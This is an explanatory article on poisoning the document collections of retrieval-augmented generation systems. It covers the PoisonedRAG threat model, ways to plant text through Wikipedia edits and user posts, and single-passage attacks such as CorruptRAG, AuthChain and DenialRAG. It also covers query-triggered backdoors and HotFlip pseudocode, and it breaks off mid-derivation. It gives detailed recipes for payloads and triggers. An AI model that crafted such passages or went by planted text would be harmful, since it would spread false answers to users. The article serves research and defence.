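# Poisoning the document collections of retrieval-augmented generation, and testing defences against adaptive attackers

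## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where an attacker can write

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a searchable collection of documents. When a user asks something, the system looks up the passages that seem most relevant, copies them into the model's input next to the question, and has the model write an answer from them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2020 paper from Facebook AI Research. A language model often gives a plausible but false answer when a question lies beyond its training data. RAG can supply the missing information from a collection that can be updated in minutes and can hold private material that no public model was trained on. AI answers in web search and many company help desks work this way.

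Outsiders can reach the collection, or corpus, more easily than any other part of the system. Anyone who can add a document to it can influence the answers without access to the model.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a town library runs a RAG system over its local-history papers, and a visitor asks in which year the iron bridge opened.

The work starts before the question arrives. Software splits each document into passages, and their size is a compromise: as Mu and colleagues explain, a passage that is too long mixes several subjects, while one that is too short loses the context that gave it meaning. An encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. When the visitor's question comes in, an encoder embeds it too, and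 the retriever gives every passage T a score against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same network), and Sim measures the similarity of two vectors, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. A dense retriever compares embeddings in this way, while a sparse retriever scores passages by the words they share with the question. Some systems add a reranker, a slower but more thorough model that reorders the retrieved passages. The software then places the selected passages and the question in a prompt, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer.

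Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question's vector be (0.6, 0.8), and let the library hold three passages:

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: the bridge opened in 1887 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| B: the foundry that cast the ironwork | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| C: a list of the town's mayors | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 |

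With k = 2 the generator receives A and B and answers 1887. Someone then adds a passage claiming that the bridge opened in 1921, with the vector (0.28, 0.96). It scores 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936, so it replaces B, and the generator receives one passage with the true year and one with the false year. Two planted passages scoring above 0.96 would push out the true record as well. The score depends on what a passage is about, not on whether it is true or who wrote it.

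All these vectors have length 1, so the dot product and the cosine are equal. They can differ for vectors of other lengths. If C's vector were (2, 0), its dot product would rise to 1.2, which would rank the list of mayors first, but its cosine would stay at 0.6.

### What counts as corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means inserting passages into a corpus so that the retriever returns them for a question the attacker has chosen and the generator gives the answer the attacker wants. The 1921 passage is a minimal case because it contains only a false statement, with no instructions to the model or unusual characters.

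In training-data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and the damage ends up in the model's parameters. Corpus poisoning, which does not change the parameters, takes effect once the index includes the poisoned passage and ends when someone finds and deletes it.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction for the model to obey in text it will process, is closer to corpus poisoning. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of corpus poisoning, tested such an attack for comparison, using passages that ordered the model to output a given answer to a given question. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions from one standard test set, against 97% for passages that simply asserted the false answer as fact. On another set, the figures were 93% and 99%. The paper also cites earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions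 with few false alarms. A passage that only asserts a false answer contains no instruction for such a detector to find.

Many poisoned passages both make false claims and give instructions. For example, a page in a company wiki might state a false refund period and tell assistants to treat all other refund policies as out of date. Phantom and ConfusedPilot likewise plant documents that carry commands, and PANDORA plants material that leads the model to bypass its safety training. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 works by the first point in the pipeline at which the attacker or defender acts, so it places all three attacks under knowledge poisoning. By that rule, the refund page is corpus poisoning with an instruction in its payload, the part of a poisoned passage that steers the generator. The rule helps operators decide where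 to guard the system, but to choose a detector they also need to know whether it responds to the false claim or the instruction.

In ordinary search manipulation, a spammer pushes a page up a list of results, and a person then decides whether to click on it and whether to believe it. In a RAG system, the generator merges several pages into one answer, so a planted page must rank well and its content must also make it into that answer. Vendors already write and place articles so that AI assistants will pick them up, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO is marketing when it promotes a real product with true claims, but when the claims are false, it is hard to distinguish from poisoning the open web.

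### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most work on corpus poisoning uses the one in *PoisonedRAG* or a variation on it.

The attacker there picks a set of target questions and a target answer for each, such as the false claim that a certain company faces bankruptcy. The attack succeeds on a question if the system gives the target answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from attacks on questions that the attacker cannot list in advance, such as everything users might ask about a given politician. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 study such open-ended targets, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address them. Much of the research on defences therefore concerns an attacker who has chosen exact questions in advance.

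Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus and cannot inspect or query the generator. In the white-box setting the attacker can read the retriever's parameters, while in the black-box setting the attacker can neither read them nor query the retriever. The white-box assumption is plausible because many operators use a retriever that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's ChatRTX framework, which uses a public retriever by default.

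Papers define "black-box" differently. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) lets a black-box adversary query the whole system and study its answers, which allows trial and error that Zou and colleagues rule out. Arzanipour and colleagues also classify adversaries by whether they have prior knowledge of the training data or the documents. Combining prior knowledge with level of model access gives four types of adversary, from an outsider who has only the system's answers to an insider who has the model's internals and some of the corpus. Success rates from papers with different assumptions are not directly comparable.

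In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker can only add a few passages to the collection, five per target question by default. They cannot change the generator's parameters, the retriever, the user's question or the passages that other people wrote. Xu and colleagues list stronger attacks, in which the attacker edits existing documents, tampers with the retriever during its training, or appends text to the user's query. A defence that fails against these attacks may still do well against an attacker who can only add text.

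### How text gets in

Zou and colleagues name three ways an attacker can write to the corpus. The attacker can edit Wikipedia if the corpus comes from there, publish fake news or a malicious website if the system crawls the web, or work inside the organisation that owns the corpus. Uploads are a fourth way, since anyone who can add a document to a shared drive or customer-support queue that feeds the index can write to the corpus.

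User posts are an especially easy way for an attacker to get text into a system that retrieves from the web. The preprint *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack on research agents, which split a question into several web searches and write a report from the results. The attacker runs many searches on a topic, notes which discussion threads keep coming up, and adds text to those threads. The threads already rank highly, so the attacker does not need to raise their rank.

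For the Wikipedia route, Zou and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents can be maliciously edited. The figure comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, where it refers more narrowly to malicious edits captured in a snapshot of the site. Malicious edits are easy to make but hard to keep in place, because volunteers revert much vandalism within minutes. People who build training sets from Wikipedia, however, download a snapshot instead of crawling the live site. The English edition's snapshots start on fixed days, twice a month, and work through the articles in order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict when a given article will be copied, to within about half an hour in most cases, and edit it just before.

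Such an edit fails if it arrives after the snapshot, or so early that somebody reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues estimate the surviving share by averaging this product over all articles:

(1 − probability of a revert before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit precedes the snapshot, otherwise 0)

With the best choice of timing, the average is 6.5%. This estimate required no actual edits, since the revert times come from 18 months of public edit history, and the bounds on timing are cautious. It holds "absent any other defensive measures", and Carlini and colleagues say that rate limits and address bans would probably keep a real attacker below it. However, the calculation assumes a single attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. For other languages, the same method gives estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

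The 6.5% figure is for edits that would survive into a snapshot intended for training. It also applies to a RAG corpus that an operator builds from a snapshot, but not to a system that fetches live pages, where a bad edit works only until someone reverts it. The same edit history suggests that editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. An attacker with one target question needs only a handful of articles, so whether anyone is watching those articles matters more to that attacker than the share of Wikipedia at risk.

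### Planted text in deployed systems

Most publicly recorded cases are demonstrations in which a journalist or researcher plants something harmless and observes the result. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then repeated the claim, according to his article, which SoylentNews reposted. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours. Google later extended its spam policy to cover the manipulation of AI answers, but similar tricks still worked, according to 24tv.ua's Ukrainian-language report *AI-чатботи легко обманути*.

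Germain had no competition, since no other page discussed the subject. A team at Fudan University tested more varied conditions in the preprint *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. From ordinary accounts on nine websites, the team posted articles about an invented concept, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will soon replace junior programmers. It then asked ten AI search tools five questions on each topic every day for a week. Eight of the ten cited the posts about the invented concept. Tools that cited the posts did not always repeat their contents. Counting from the day each tool first cited the posts, Grok linked to a post in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 53% of them. Perplexity linked to a post in 13 of 35 answers and repeated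 no planted details.

The planted posts on the other two topics did poorly. Among the four tools that search the English-language web, only Perplexity cited a post about programmers, and none cited a post about the keyboard. Competition from existing pages may explain the result for programmers, but it does not explain the keyboard result well, because the keyboard was as fictitious as the concept. The topics differed in several ways, and the researchers do not claim to know which difference mattered.

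In 2024 the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were presenting it as real within weeks. That speed suggests the chatbots found the studies through live search rather than training, but the account does not establish which. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a preprint, reports a controlled experiment on AI research agents in which a single fabricated dataset fully steered the final write-up in 49.56% of runs, with no warning to the reader.

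Evidence of people doing this for gain is thinner, and the best of it concerns commercial promotion. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a Chinese generative engine optimisation (GEO) operation in the preprint *GEOHunter*. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, then followed client names from the accounts that published them to other accounts. This led them to 1,985 accounts with 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms. They then put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants and checked the cited pages they could retrieve. The network's share of these pages was 4.5% counting only pages by accounts they had identified, and 20% counting every page that named the client, which includes some honest coverage. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client, compared with 68% for the leading brand in the same category.

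The 52% is an association, because Tang and colleagues did not remove the articles to see whether the clients would disappear from the answers. They also inferred from posting patterns and wording that nearly all of the articles were paid for, and a paid article isn't necessarily false. Still, the operation is real and large, and it targets the same step as *PoisonedRAG*. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 came closer to a causal test. Tang and colleagues report that it showed a GEO service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind.

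NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides a counterexample. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still disputed the stories in most cases. NewsGuard had fact-checks of these stories, so the retrievers probably had access to accurate information, which they did not have for Germain's hot dogs.

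All of these deployed systems search the open web, and the planted text was ordinary prose. None of the documented cases involves hostile poisoning of a company's private corpus, which much of the research addresses. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or disclose them.

### Test sets and measures

Laboratory studies mostly use the same three sets of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage. MS MARCO draws on Bing queries. The sizes below and the accuracy without poison are from Zou and colleagues, who used 100 target questions with short factual answers from each set.

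| Test set | Source of the corpus | Passages | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% |
| MS MARCO | Web pages found through Bing | 8,841,823 | 83% |

Five poisoned passages in the Natural Questions corpus amount to about two in a million.

Attack success rate is the share of target questions on which the system gives the target answer. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the system's output. For black-box poison on Natural Questions with GPT-4 as the generator, this rule gave a success rate of 97%, while human judges found 92%. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly, and it means little unless the author says whether poison was present. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because the system can also give a wrong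 answer other than the target answer.

A detector gives each passage a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it flags, and its miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through. Suppose three poisoned passages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags one clean passage in four and misses one poisoned passage in three. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the false-positive rate to zero but raises the miss rate to two in three.

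AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the poisoned passage scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. False alarms and misses depend on which threshold the operator picks, called the detector's operating point, but the AUROC does not.

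## The two conditions a poisoned passage must meet

For a poisoned passage to work, the retriever must pick it out of millions of others, and the generator must then take its answer from it. Zou and colleagues derived a condition for each step from a formal statement of the attacker's goal. Later researchers have borrowed from the group's method, PoisonedRAG, and compared their own attacks with it.

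### From the attacker's goal to two conditions

Suppose the attacker has M target questions, Q_1 to Q_M, with target answers R_1 to R_M, and can insert N passages for each question. Call the corpus D and the full set of inserted passages Γ. Let E(Q, D ∪ Γ) stand for the k passages that the retriever returns for a question Q once the poison is in the corpus. The attacker looks for the Γ that maximises

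(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i]

The expression is the attack success rate. The sum runs over all M questions, and 1[...] equals 1 if the generator gives the target answer and 0 otherwise.

An attacker cannot directly maximise the chance that the attack succeeds. Under the threat model, the attacker cannot see the corpus or the generator, and even with full access, ordinary gradient methods would fail on the whole pipeline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that some steps, such as the generator's choice of the most probable next word, have no usable gradient. The cut-off at the top k passages has the same problem, since a passage is either retrieved or not.

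Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two tests that an attacker can apply to one passage P at a time:

- **Retrieval condition:** P is among the k passages that the retriever returns for Q. For this, its embedding must lie close to the question's.
- **Generation condition:** the generator answers R when P is the only passage it receives.

They call both conditions necessary, but only the first strictly is, because a passage that never reaches the generator cannot affect the answer. The second concerns P alone, whereas in use P arrives alongside other passages. A generator that follows P on its own may not follow it when the others disagree, and two passages might together produce an answer that neither would produce alone. The second condition is therefore a proxy, and rests only on the assumption that a passage that works by itself is more likely to work alongside others.

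### Retrieval trigger and payload

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. A text that supports the false answer convincingly may differ so much from the question's wording that it scores too low to be retrieved.

PoisonedRAG uses a separate piece of text to meet each condition. The passage is P = S ⊕ I, where S is the retrieval trigger, I is the payload, and ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The attacker writes the payload first, then chooses a trigger that raises the joined text's retrieval score without interfering with the payload's effect.

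To write the payload, the attacker asks a language model for a short text, about 30 words in the experiments, that supports the target answer. The attacker then gives a model this text as its only context and asks it the target question. If the model does not give the target answer, the attacker generates another text, up to a set number of attempts. When GPT-4 generated the texts, this took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage, depending on the test set. The attacker runs these checks on a model they choose and never queries the target system.

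In the black-box setting, the attacker uses the target question as the trigger and places it in front of the payload. In the white-box setting, the attacker starts with the question and replaces its words using the retriever's gradients.

The library's iron bridge example shows why the split helps. The question had the vector (0.6, 0.8), and with k = 2 the retriever returned passage A, which gives the true year of 1887 and scores 0.96, and passage B, about the foundry, which scores 0.80. Suppose the target answer is 1921 and the payload is a sentence about the mayor cutting the ribbon that year. A generator given only this sentence answers 1921, so the payload meets the generation condition. But the sentence is mostly about the mayor, and if its vector is (1, 0), like that of the list of mayors, it scores 0.60 and the retriever leaves it out. A copy of the question would score 1.00 and come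 first, but it contains no year, so it would fail the generation condition.

Now join the two. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the encoder places the joined text midway between its parts and rescales the result to length 1:

(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8), which rescales to (0.894, 0.447)

Score: 0.6 × 0.894 + 0.8 × 0.447 ≈ 0.89

The joined passage displaces B, so the generator receives one passage with 1887 and one with 1921. Real encoders do not average so neatly, but the effect still occurs. On Natural Questions, putting the question in front of the payloads as a trigger raised their share of the retrieved places from 48% to 96%.

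### Testing whether both conditions matter

Zou and colleagues inserted five passages per target question, retrieved the top five passages with the dense retriever Contriever, and generated answers with Google's PaLM 2. In this set-up, their black-box attack reached the 97% success rate on Natural Questions against 2,681,468 clean passages. In a Wikipedia corpus about eight times as large, it succeeded on 95% of the same questions. The bigger corpus gave little protection because a planted passage has to outrank only the few passages closest to the question.

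They also tested passages that met only one of the conditions. In this table, the first figure is the attack success rate, and the figure in brackets is the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Inserted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 1% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 3% (97%) |
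| A string tuned to force the answer | 2% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| Payload alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Injected instruction containing the question | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| Question plus payload | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

In the first two rows, the planted text met only the retrieval condition. It filled nearly every place in the results and pushed out the true evidence, but it gave the generator no false answer to repeat. The third row shows the opposite failure. The researchers adapted GCG, a method from jailbreaking research, to search for strings that would make a model output the target answer, but the retriever never returned them.

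The payload's results differ between test sets. On HotpotQA, it filled 99% of the places and succeeded on every question without a trigger. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or things, and a text that answers one probably repeats enough of those names to rank well. An attack must meet both conditions, but it does not always need a separate part for each.

The instructions scored lower on Natural Questions partly because they filled only 73% of the retrieved places. On HotpotQA, where they filled 99%, they came within six points of the full attack. The comparison therefore does not show that generators follow false claims much more readily than they follow instructions.

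The headline figure comes from a setting that is easy for the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so nearly all the passages the generator received were poisoned. When the researchers instead fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, the success rate on Natural Questions was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. With one poisoned passage, the rate was 54% on HotpotQA and 44% on MS MARCO.

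Some failures came from the payloads themselves. In one, GPT-4 wrote that an ion typically known as acetate is now called sulfate, and GPT-3.5, given this text, answered acetate. Another payload placed its false claim in an alternate universe, and the generator repeated that qualification along with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues suggest that payloads would work better if they left out the correct answer, but two later attacks mention it on purpose.

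Passages planted in the black-box attack appeared in the retrieval results for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who spot-checks a system with ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

### Attacks that wait for a phrase in the question

The word "trigger" has two meanings in this literature. A retrieval trigger is part of the poisoned passage, while a query trigger is a word or phrase in the user's question. With a query trigger, the poison has no effect until someone asks a question that contains the trigger.

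One such attack is Phantom (2024), which Zhang and colleagues describe as planting texts that steer answers towards biased or harmful output whenever a question contains the trigger words. BadRAG (2024) lets the attacker choose among many kinds of query trigger, according to *One Shot Dominance* (2025), and aims at privacy breaches and denial of service. Both are white-box attacks. AgentPoison applies the idea to agents, planting passages in the memory or document collection that an agent consults before it acts.

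Adding a third coordinate to the library's vectors shows how one passage can match a phrase instead of a subject. Suppose this coordinate is 0 for every ordinary text, and the phrase "for my school project" raises it to 0.8 in any question. The bridge question changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). A poisoned passage at (0, 0, 1) scores 0 against the original question and 0.8 against the new one, while the true record A scores 0.576 against the new one. A question about mayors changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the same passage again scores 0.8, while the list of mayors scores 0.6. The retriever therefore returns the poisoned passage for every question that includes the phrase and for no question without it.

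The attacker no longer has to predict the question, only a phrase that will occur in it. Users will supply an ordinary phrase, such as a politician's name, themselves. If the phrase is unusual, the attacker also needs a way to get it into people's questions, a step PoisonedRAG does not require.

### One passage against true evidence

Five planted passages per question take more effort than one and are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG is effective only when its passages outnumber those supporting the true answer. To see how many that would take, they ran 50 Natural Questions queries through a clean system and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. A single poisoned passage therefore usually competes with at most two true passages and some irrelevant ones.

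Their own results suggest that outnumbering the clean passages helps but is not essential. With only one poisoned passage, black-box PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions queries, depending on the generator. An injected instruction did better with one passage, at 67% to 85%, whereas Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG did better with five.

Three newer attacks use one passage and differ in how they deal with the true evidence around it.

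**CorruptRAG**, Zhang and colleagues' attack, begins its passage with the question, as PoisonedRAG does. The payload then describes the true answer as one that outdated texts still repeat, and the target answer as confirmed by the latest data. In the library example, it would describe 1887 as a figure from superseded records. This gives the generator a reason to discount the true passages, so the poisoned passage does not need to outnumber them. One version fills in a fixed template. In a second, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect related questions. On Natural Questions, the two versions succeeded on 85% to 97% of queries with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. A defence that strengthened the correct evidence in the context reduced the success rate of one-passage PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of the CorruptRAG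 template only from 97% to 80%.

An attacker must know the true answer to write such a passage, but not to use PoisonedRAG. This is a small obstacle, since anyone who can use the system can ask it the question first.

**AuthChain**, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, is for questions that link several facts. The paper gives three reasons why a lone passage fails: models favour answers that several documents share, they favour answers that match what they learned in training, and a question pasted into a document looks unnatural. AuthChain's response has three stages:

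1. A language model extracts what the question asks for, the people and things it names, and the relations between them. It then drafts a text that gives the target answer.
2. A second model checks whether the draft covers every name and relation, and a third revises it until it does. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The result reads as one complete chain of evidence, while each true passage may hold only a link.
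3. Another model adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date, to outweigh what the generator already knows.

The passage does not repeat the question word for word, yet retrieval was on average only 2.3% below PoisonedRAG's. The attack's success rate, averaged across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. These rates are 21.7 to 36.7 percentage points above those of one-passage PoisonedRAG.

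**DenialRAG** (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026, preprint) is the most direct of the three. It places the question before a passage of at most 100 words. The passage states the target answer, then names the true answer and gives a reason to dismiss it, and ends by citing an official record. A version for the library would call 1887 a common mistake and say that it was actually the year the foundry cast the ironwork.

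Tests on four models removed or changed one element of the poisoned passage at a time to show which ones made the attack work. Without the denial, the average success rate fell by 17 points. The denial was less effective when it did not name the true answer or when it came in the last sentence. Naming the true answer therefore seems to help an attacker, provided that the passage rejects it at once. Adding more clean passages did little to reduce the success rate, which stayed between 87% and 93% on Mistral-7B and between 83% and 90% on LLaMA-3.1-8B as the number of retrieved passages rose from 1 to 20.

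Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran the older attacks, and their success rates are often much lower than those first reported. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the prose version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 44% of queries, compared with 85% in Zhang and colleagues' test. One-passage PoisonedRAG fell from 52% to 33%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only those that the system answered correctly without poison, so the true evidence or the model's own knowledge was already good enough to produce the right answer. Differences in prompts and in how they rebuilt the attacks could also matter, so a success rate reported for one of these attacks may not carry over to another team's setup.

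The scoring may also overstate an attack's success when the output mentions both answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target answer appears in the output. A reply saying that sources disagree between 1887 and 1921 therefore counts as a success for the attacker, even though it alerts the user to the conflict.

### Whether newer generators still follow the passage

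The 97% figure comes from tests on PaLM 2. The other generators in the PoisonedRAG experiments were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all from 2022 and 2023. A newer model might check a passage against what it learned in training, or reason about conflicting sources before it answers.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five one-passage attacks on eight models, including several from 2025 and 2026. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent:

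| Generator | PoisonedRAG | Direct injection | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 50 | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56 | 84 | 83 | 66 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 86 | 73 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 | 51 | 44 | 55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 84 | 65 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 | 60 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 54 | 38 | 76 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 34 | 48 | 60 | 60 |

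Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. GPT-5.2 gave the target answer more often than the older GPT-4o under every attack on all three test sets. GPT-5.5 resisted most attacks better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against it on 76% of queries in Natural Questions, 91% in HotpotQA and 69% in MS MARCO.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that CorruptRAG persists because it claims that the answer has changed. A model that learned the true answer in training can use it to reject a flat contradiction, such as the one in DenialRAG, but not a claimed update, because retrieval is supposed to supply updates. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism, but it fits the results for GPT-5.5, where CorruptRAG did best and the two attacks that rely on contradiction or borrowed authority did worst.

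Direct injection succeeded on 91% to 99% of queries with GPT-5.2, far more than with GPT-4o or GPT-5.5. An attacker who does not know which generator a system uses therefore cannot be sure of choosing the best attack. The highest figure in each row applies to an attacker who guesses the best attack or can try several attacks.

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It targets DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 with one passage per question. The passage imitates the target model's reasoning by beginning an argument, working through the evidence and drawing the attacker's conclusion. An attacking model, Kimi K2, drafts the passage and revises it for up to three rounds. If the retriever did not return the draft, Kimi K2 makes it more relevant to the question. If the retriever returned it but the target model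 rejected it, Kimi K2 finds the evidence that the target relied on and adds a rebuttal.

Song and colleagues report the two conditions separately, which makes the cause of a failure visible. For a single passage, the overall success rate is the product of two rates:

success rate = share of passages retrieved × share of retrieved passages that mislead the model

For DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions, the revised passages reached the generator 99% of the time and misled it in 66.7% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 66%. The first drafts reached it 91% of the time but misled it in only 30.8% of those cases, for an overall rate of 28%. Nearly all the improvement came from meeting the generation condition more often. Across the three test sets, the revised passages had overall success rates of 66% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1, 71% to 80% for Qwen3 and 52% to 71% for GLM-4.5. The researchers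 checked every outcome by hand rather than by string matching.

This attacker has far more access than the one in PoisonedRAG. It can query the system repeatedly and see the final answer, the model's reasoning and the retrieved documents. A provider that hides the reasoning would remove some of the feedback used to revise the passages. Passages tuned to one model usually worked less well on another. On Natural Questions, every such transfer lowered the success rate, by 19% to 65%.

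Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A passage containing an instruction to ignore all other context succeeded on 65% of MS MARCO questions with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning model. The success rate of one-passage PoisonedRAG fell only from 58% to 51%, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions. For this pair of small models, reasoning helped against a direct command but gave little protection against a false claim presented as fact.

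Neither study repeated the five-passage experiment on its newer models or tested a generator from Anthropic or Google. Their results show that one passage can still meet the generation condition with several models from 2025 and 2026, but how often it does so depends heavily on how the passage treats the true answer.

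## Crafting passages by gradient-based token replacement

A copy of the target question works as a retrieval trigger when the attacker knows the question in advance and the payload is about the same subject. The attacker needs a better trigger to make one passage rank well for hundreds of differently worded questions, or to promote text that has little to do with them. An attacker who can read the retriever's parameters can compute such a trigger. Most methods, including the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, build on the HotFlip algorithm, which improves a text one small replacement at a time.

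### Why text cannot simply follow a gradient

The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. An attacker can make such a change directly to an image, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter, but not to text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. The gradient shows how a token's vector should move, but the new position almost never matches a real token's vector. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) point out in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that ordinary gradient descent on these vectors may end at a point that corresponds to no valid text.

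Trying every possible text is also infeasible. Su and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10^135 passages of 30 tokens.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way round this for a different purpose, which was to make news classifiers fail by changing a few characters. They used the gradient only to estimate which replacements were worth making. Let S be the score the attacker wants to raise, e_a the vector of the token now at some position, and e_b the vector of a possible replacement. The usual straight-line approximation gives

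S(with b) − S(with a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g, where g is the gradient of S with respect to e_a

The original paper writes this estimate in another form, representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. A flip from a to b adds −1 at a's place and +1 at b's, so the estimated gain is the derivative at b minus the derivative at a. Multiplying by the table of token vectors turns this difference into the dot product above.

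An attacker would have to run the model 1.5 million times to test every single-token replacement in a 50-token passage with a vocabulary of 30,000. HotFlip estimates how each replacement would change the score using only one forward pass, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

For retrieval, S is the similarity between the passage and the questions the attacker cares about. The attack then runs as follows:

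```
start with a passage of fixed length
repeat for a set number of steps:
    pick a position i at random
    g = gradient of the similarity with respect to the token vector at i
    for every token v in the vocabulary:
        estimate[v] = e_v · g
    candidates = the 100 tokens with the highest estimates
    for every candidate:
        put it at position i and compute the true similarity
    if the best candidate beats the current passage:
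        keep it
return the passage
```

The estimate leaves out e_a · g because that term is the same for every candidate and does not affect their order.

### A worked example

Take the library's question about the iron bridge, with the vector q = (0.6, 0.8), and a vocabulary of four words:

mayor (1, 0), bridge (0.2, 1.6), river (0, 1), girder (−1, 2)

The toy encoder averages the word vectors of a passage and rescales the result to length 1. The starting passage, "mayor mayor", has an average of (1, 0), so its similarity to the question is 0.6.

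For this encoder, the gradient with respect to one of n word vectors is

g = (q − S u) / (n |m|)

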